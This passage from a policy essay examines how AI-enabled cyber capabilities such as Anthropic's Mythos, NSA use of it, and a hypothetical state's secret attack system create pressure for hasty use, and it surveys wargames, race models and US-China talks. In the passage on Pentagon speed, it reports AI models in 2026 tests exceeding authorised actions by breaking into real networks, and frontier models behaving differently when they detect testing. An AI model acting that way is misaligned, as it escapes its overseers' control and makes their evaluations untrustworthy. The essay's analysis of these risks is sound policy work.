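Mythos also threatens the zero-days that governments have already stockpiled. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with the model, and that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Some of those flaws may be ones that an intelligence agency was saving, though nobody outside the agencies knows how many, and flaws that have been found may still go unrepaired. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) says that the NSA's tests reportedly revealed several flaws it had overlooked in its own systems.

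A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. The average life in the RAND study implies that a zero-day has about an 87 per cent chance of lasting another year. If defenders used AI to find and repair half of the flaws that would otherwise have lasted, that chance would fall to about 44 per cent, and the chance that an attack needing four flaws would still work after a year would fall from 57 per cent to less than 4. In the threshold model, with everything else unchanged and no penalty for use, the owner of a single flaw should then use it at once instead of waiting for stakes of 3. If each use carries a penalty of 4, the best threshold is 5 both before and after the change.

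So AI should make states quicker to spy with their zero-days, but it gives them much less reason to start a war with them. Spying and attacking can be two stages of the same operation. A state can use a flaw today to get into a rival's network, leave itself a hidden way back in, and save the damage for a crisis. During the Biden administration, Chinese hackers got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. Such hidden access is itself a clandestine capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, so both sides might expect to win.

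AI also lets its owner find new flaws to replace lost ones, as Arden's system would. A state with no such AI and only a small stock of zero-days that took years to collect is under more pressure to use them soon.

### Mythos at the NSA

The NSA got to keep Mythos even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was in a dispute with Anthropic, the model's maker. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and banned its products. When Anthropic announced Mythos about two months later, "panic set in," a former official told The New York Times. The Pentagon had barred itself from using what might be the most powerful cyberweapon yet.

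By August the NSA was using versions of the model experimentally, to test the American military's defences and to look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials said critical tests of its ability to break into highly protected foreign networks were under way. One recently departed senior official said shutting off access would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

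This remark is the clearest public sign of pressure, but it is about keeping a capability rather than attacking with it. It would make sense even if the NSA never used Mythos against anyone, because NSA officials also argued that repairing the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without the model.

Reports of offensive use are less certain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. But it was unclear whether the NSA was using the model in live operations, or whether the engineers were helping with any. According to TechSpot, the reasoning behind the arrangement is that rivals are probably using similar systems, so an early advantage matters. The pressure here comes from believing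 that others have the capability too, whereas Arden's ministers feel hurried because they think they alone have it.

American policy has also been too inconsistent to look like a plan for exploiting a brief advantage. In June the White House imposed limits that cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, a newer version (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The government also barred foreigners from using Anthropic's model, including some of the engineers who built it, and lifted the ban two weeks later without explanation. A government determined to use the model before China caught up would probably not have taken it away from some of its own hackers.

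There is no public evidence that a state has used AI early to exploit a secret lead. The best-documented military use of AI is in the war with Iran. The Pentagon reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models before and during the fighting, and CPO Magazine reports that the military has used them to summarise information for analysts and plan logistics. Claude was also part of Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes, until the Pentagon removed it. But Claude was a well-known commercial product, and the United States used it because the country was at war.

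The lack of evidence doesn't prove much. If the NSA had used Mythos to break into a Chinese network, the agency and the victim might both have reasons to keep quiet, or the victim might not know. Stuxnet went undetected for 17 months, and by October 2026 only about six months had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos.

### The Pentagon's preference for speed

Pressure to field AI quickly is much easier to document. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI Acceleration Strategy. In The Cipher Brief's paraphrase, speed wins, and the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports a similar comparison, in which slow adoption is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning that a model may not reliably do what its makers and users want.

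The Pentagon's judgement is reasonable for some tasks. If a model summarises supply reports badly, an officer can check the summaries and switch the model off, and waiting a year for a perfect one would waste a lot of time. But a break-in to a foreign military network may be impossible to undo, so a single rule about speed can't be right for both tasks. The strategy is also public and responds to competition with China in general, so it isn't evidence that American leaders think a particular secret is about to expire.

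During tests in 2026, several AI models went beyond what their testers had authorised, in some cases by breaking into real companies' networks. Arden would want its system to reach Brevia's air-defence command and stop there. If the system went on into the network that controls Brevia's nuclear weapons, Brevia's leaders could not know that nobody had ordered it to. If it spread to a third country, Arden would have attacked a state it had no quarrel with.

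Longer testing would help less than expected. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Nine successes in ten on copies of Brevia's networks might therefore be a poor guide to what the system would do on the real ones. Arden's engineers would need time to invent better tests as well as to run them, and a hurried ministry is unlikely to give them time for both.

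### Elbaum's window of exclusive access

Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon keep its advantage despite distillation by placing liaison officers inside the leading AI companies. When the officers learned of a breakthrough, the Pentagon and the company would stagger the model's release so that the military had it for a time before the public did. During that time, the Pentagon would adapt the model with recent field data, under automated safety checks, and build it into its systems.

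The proposal would probably slow distillation, but it would also deliberately create a secret lead that expires on a known date. Suppose the window lasts three months and proper testing of an attack takes six months. The Pentagon would then have to choose between using the model before the tests are finished and losing the exclusive access it bargained for. Elbaum's safety checks would help only if officers couldn't waive them as the deadline approached.

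Who else gets access during the window matters a great deal. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos also created a period of exclusive use, but many of the organisations that received it were using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. If only the military had the model, power companies and hospitals could not start their repairs until the public release, when criminals and foreign agencies could get the same model.

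### What players did in simulated AI races

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have used games to explore how an AI race might go. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams. Two usually represent the United States and China, and the others represent technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

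Each turn stands for about two years. In it, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides what AI research to do. All the teams choose before seeing what the others have done, and they can keep actions or research secret. A facilitator then works out the results from each team's budget, its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and often a dice roll. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

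In quite a few games, the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The attackers feared what would happen if the other side won; they were not trying to use a secret lead before it expired. If real states behave like this, the danger of an AI lead comes at least as much from the follower as from the leader.

The games' facilitators noticed that building up cyber power could be more destabilizing than building up ordinary military power, and suggested that this was because players could see ordinary forces growing but not cyber ones. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Often one side led in AI and the other in cyber power, and a theft in the last turn wiped out the AI leader's advantage. In the few games where players had agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, someone usually cheated.

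The leaders rushed to deploy. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Yet many of the players worked in AI or were training to, and had spent much of the game telling others how important safety was.

This is suggestive, but there are good reasons to discount it. The game rewards teams for reaching the technology, and many deployments came on the final turn, when teams had nothing to gain by waiting. A real government would expect to have later years in which to benefit. A failed roll also hurt nobody. The findings come from three facilitators who helped design the game. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so they relied heavily on memory. They also judged what the players' actions would achieve, so some of the patterns may reflect their own ideas about how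 a race would go.

### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

Much of the fear in these games comes from the idea that the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else, and some people expect the same in reality. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. CIA Director John Ratcliffe has compared AI capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons".

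If a six-month lead could be decisive, the leader would believe that its advantage was enormous and that it had only six months to make that advantage permanent. These are the two beliefs that cause real haste in the threshold model. The actual size of the advantage would depend on the speed of progress. If AI systems doubled in some relevant ability every year, a six-month lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If they doubled every month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable.

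In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that even if superintelligence would be decisive, the United States should not race to build it, because the assumptions that make the race attractive also make it extremely dangerous. An AI could be decisive only if it improved too quickly for rivals to respond and could defeat their nuclear deterrents. But makers are most likely to lose control of an AI that improves very quickly, and an AI that could overpower a great power's armed forces could overpower its owner's too. Its controllers would also gain enormous power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think would probably destroy American democracy.

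Rivals would have reason to attack before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, but it would be preventive in the sense used here. A state could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if they thought they could win the race themselves, or if it kept the project secret. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project so large. The state may be able to hide only how close the work is to success, which could be worse.

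They describe the choice to race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does too. Suppose each state gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. If Arden thinks Brevia will hold back with probability q, then holding back is worth 3q to Arden and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Arden should hold back if q is more than one half, but secrecy makes it hard for Arden to be that confident.

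This result depends on valuing racing alone at 2. Someone who thinks Arden could win alone and keep control of its AI might value it at 4. Racing would then be worth 1 + 3q, which is always more than the 3q from not racing, so Arden should race whatever it expects Brevia to do. Katzke and Futerman agree with their opponents that superintelligence would be extremely powerful, but they disagree mainly about whether winning would be safe.

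*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reaches a similar conclusion with weaker assumptions. The three risks are that the rival wins anyway, that the race causes a war, and that people lose control of AI. The paper takes no firm position on whether a lead would be decisive, and cites James Fearon's view that states could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But leaders who doubted that these countermeasures would work might still strike early in a crisis.

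The same paper gives several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take a similar risk if they saw a rival's AI improving extremely fast. According to the paper, China does not so far seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but an American rush to get there first could lead it to start.

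## Measures that could lower the pressure, and their costs

Arden's ministers could lower the pressure on themselves without giving up their system or trusting Brevia. The easiest step is to check their beliefs about the system. So far they have relied on the laboratory to tell them what the system can do, and on one intelligence service to tell them that nobody else has it.

### Correcting the estimate

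Outside reviewers could test both beliefs, provided they saw everything, including the failed trials and the raw intelligence on Brevia, and their careers didn't depend on the programme. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* pairs independent review with phased investment, which means paying for a programme in stages. If each payment depends on passing a test, the reviewers should set the test, because a laboratory that sets its own will be tempted to choose an easy one.

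The threshold example suggests that reviewers should first find out what the system can really do. Arden makes two mistakes in that example. Correcting only its inflated idea of what an attack would achieve raises the threshold from 3 to 5, the right level. Correcting only its belief that the system would soon stop working raises it to 4.

Arden could also test whether its analysts would detect a secret laboratory like its own. It could give analysts who don't know about the laboratory the kind of information it normally gets about Brevia, but collected about Arden itself. If only one analyst in five noticed the laboratory, ministers would know that finding no sign of similar work in Brevia means little. The test is imperfect, since Brevia may be better or worse than Arden at hiding things.

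An easier correction is for a state to assume by default that its rivals hide as much as it does. This works well for two similar states, but it can create false fears. If the Allies had applied it to Germany in 1944, they would have imagined a German bomb project as big as their own. The assumption is a sensible starting point, but states should revise it in either direction as evidence warrants.

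Review has two drawbacks. Adding ten reviewers to the two hundred people who know about the system would increase the number who could leak it by 5 per cent. The more awkward drawback is that an honest review may show that a lead ministers thought durable is fragile. In the testing example, ministers who learned this would cut testing from nine months to three, making the system more dangerous when they used it.

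### Slowing the decay

A state that expects its advantage to last has less reason to hurry, so better protection of secrets can lower the pressure. Preventing the theft of a model's weights matters most. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that the leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled state attackers from stealing their work.

Tighter security does not prevent independent discovery or routine software repairs. It can also shut out people who might find the system's faults. Arden can avoid some of this harm by limiting who can copy the weights, which very few people need to do, while telling many more people what the system is for and how it has failed.

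A leading state can also choose to innovate more slowly than it could. The political scientist Leo Blanken and the economist Jason Lepore modelled competition in military technology and found that this can sometimes make a lead last longer. Each new weapon the state introduces gives its rivals something to copy, and may make its own older weapons obsolete. When Britain introduced the *Dreadnought*, its large stock of older battleships suddenly counted for much less against Germany. In *America Needs a New ‘Dreadnought Strategy’*, Blanken (2017) applied the idea to the United States and argued that slower military research could help prevent the rise of dangerous rivals.

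An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows when this might work. Arden's existing weapons give it an advantage worth 10 a year. A new weapon would raise that to 16 until Brevia had it too. After that, Arden's larger stock of older weapons would matter less, and its advantage would fall to 4. The table gives Arden's total advantage over ten years.

| What Brevia can do | Arden fields the weapon now | Arden holds it back |
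|---|---|---|
| Copy it in two years, but not invent it | 64 | **100** |
| Copy it in eight years, but not invent it | **136** | 100 |
| Copy it in two years, or invent it in three | **64** | 58 |

Holding back makes sense when the rival would copy the weapon quickly but would not invent it on its own. With these numbers, Arden should field the weapon if copying would take more than five years. It should also do so if Brevia is about to invent the weapon anyway, since waiting would then protect very little. Secrecy makes this rule hard to apply, because Arden has to know how much of Brevia's progress depends on Arden's. A state that wrongly thinks its rival can only imitate will slow down and may lose its lead.

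Britain often followed something like this policy in the nineteenth century. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad, *Gloire*, in 1859, and Britain answered the next year with *Warrior*, which was bigger and faster. Britain could let others go first because it had the shipyards to overtake them. No state can be as sure of overtaking a rival whose software may improve in a few weeks.

### Removing the occasion

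A treaty can sometimes leave a state with its means of surprise but no good moment to use it. Axelrod remarked in a footnote to his 1979 article that negotiators can sometimes divide a treaty into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that neither side ever gains by breaking it with a surprise. He gave staged troop withdrawals and some staged arms-control agreements as examples.

Suppose Arden and Brevia agree to withdraw their forces from the islands around the gas field. If both leave on one day, a side that cheats gains 12. If they leave in four equal stages, cheating at any stage gains only 3. Each use of Arden's system subtracts 4 from its gain, so a surprise attack is worth 8 in the first case and −1 in the second. The stages have to be fairly equal, because if the first three were worth 2 each and the last 6, Arden would do best to comply until the last stage and then attack.

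Equal stages won't persuade an owner to wait if using the capability has no downside. An owner who knows that the stakes will always be 3 gains nothing by waiting and might as well use it at once. Staging is therefore better at delaying an attack that could start a war than at delaying spying. It also controls only the stakes that come from the treaty. A coup in a neighbouring country could raise the stakes at any time, whatever Arden and Brevia had agreed about the islands.

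### A separate authority over release

Better estimates and longer leads create time for testing, but ministers may not use it. One safeguard is to let people who didn't build the system, and who gain nothing from meeting its deadline, decide whether it is ready. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the investigating board similarly recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them but have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

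Such an authority would be most useful when the builders underrate the faults in their own work. In the testing example, ministers who underrated the risk tested for only three months, even with a durable lead. An authority that knew the true risk would have required nine months, cutting the chance of an accident from 20 to 5 per cent.

The authority may say no too often. It has an incentive to keep testing, because people will blame it for an accident but seldom for a delay. If Arden's lead were fragile, insisting on nine months of testing instead of three would lose nearly two-thirds of the system's value. In wartime, people could also die because of the delay, as they did with radar-jamming foil.

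Ministers therefore need a way to overrule the authority, but they should have to do it in writing and state the risk they are accepting. Repairs to Arden's own power stations should follow a faster procedure than a break-in at Brevia's air-defence command. The authority also needs its own engineers, because it will probably repeat the laboratory's mistakes if it depends on the laboratory for all its evidence.

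### Disclosure and verification

Arden can do all of this alone, but Brevia will still not know what Arden is hiding. Partial disclosure might help. Arden's system is a mixed case under Green and Long's conditions, because it can replace the flaws it loses, but Brevia could start checking its own networks on the day of the disclosure.

Verification would let each side check the other's claims, but scholars disagree about whether this is possible for AI. Katzke and Futerman think states could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, because such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. They say verification has succeeded under those conditions in the past. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are much more pessimistic about AI in general, because civilian and military systems are often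 functionally identical and inspectors would have to look deep into each country's military and economic secrets.

These views conflict less than they seem to. A project that used a large share of a country's best chips might be visible in the way Katzke and Futerman expect. Arden's system could be harder to detect, because two hundred people built it from an existing model, and an inspector could walk past the computers without noticing anything unusual.

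Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to control all AI. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products, or because staying out would lose them valuable markets. This could work for systems that a state doesn't mind others knowing about, but states would be least willing to label their clandestine capabilities.

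### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started with something more modest. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. He kept controls on chip exports out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Five days later the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one calls the subject AI. (President Trump dislikes that term and prefers "super intelligence".)

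On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments set the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

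Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's published remarks were more general, calling for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments also still had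 to decide which operations count as major.

Even a detailed and verified rule against AI systems starting a war by themselves would do little about secret leads. The concern with secret leads is that ministers may choose to attack too soon, which the rule would allow as long as they signed the order.

The incident channel is more relevant. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the two countries would be likely to use it if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either one. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says both leaders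 should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

A channel would work best for an accident with a publicly known commercial model, and would be harder to use for one with a secret system. If Arden's secret system wandered into the network that controls Brevia's nuclear weapons, a quick warning might prevent a terrible misunderstanding. But Arden would have to reveal the system's existence and where it had gone, and Brevia might suspect that Arden was passing off an attack as an accident. Brevia would be more likely to believe the warning if officials on both sides had already handled smaller incidents together. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly urge the two governments to talk regularly before they need to.

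The competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote use of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to think it can catch up.

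### The dispute about openness

Most of these measures involve sharing more information. That can correct a false belief, such as the missile gap, but it can also show a rival that a race is worth entering or give it a design to copy. In some race models, rivals who know each other's capabilities take fewer precautions. Debs and Monteiro's work implies that a state that can see a rival's programme may threaten to attack before the programme is finished.

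Karl Mueller's list of ways to prevent such an attack, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contains the same conflict. A state can protect its AI programme by hiding and hardening its facilities, or reassure its rivals with transparency and offers to share technology, but it can't fully do both. It can also threaten retaliation, but this works badly against sabotage or a cyberattack that nobody can trace.

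Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same volume for more openness and a faster passage to AGI. She thinks the greatest danger is the long period before AGI, when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are, and so assume the worst about one another. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Moving faster would shorten the dangerous period, she argues, if the leading governments could follow one another's progress through published test results and estimates of computing power, without having to publish their code.

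Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect their own economies. If several countries ran such simulations under shared rules, their leaders might at least agree on a move's likely effects. She admits that a country that opens up alone could be at a disadvantage, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage, so she proposes opening up in small, verifiable steps.

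Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the speed itself is dangerous. In his chapter he accepts that competition has benefits, but expects companies and countries to cut corners if nothing restrains it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He grants that some of this change comes from better safety procedures. He proposes strict safety and security standards that states adopt and verify worldwide.

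Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about dates. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Her argument is much stronger on her timetable than on his. If each ambiguous year carries a 1 per cent chance of war, shortening the period from 20 years to ten lowers the total risk from about 18 per cent to 10, but shortening it from three years to eighteen months lowers the risk only from 3 per cent to 1.5. Speed may also make each year more dangerous. If it doubled the yearly risk, ten fast years would be as dangerous as 20 slow ones, without counting the accidents that worry Brundage.

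Reaching AGI also might not end the ambiguity, since each state could still hide how good its system was and what it was using it for. The missile gap ended after American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union and found very few missiles, not because either side had finished building them. Kreps's case for letting rivals see more is therefore stronger than her case for going faster, and a government can accept the first without the second.
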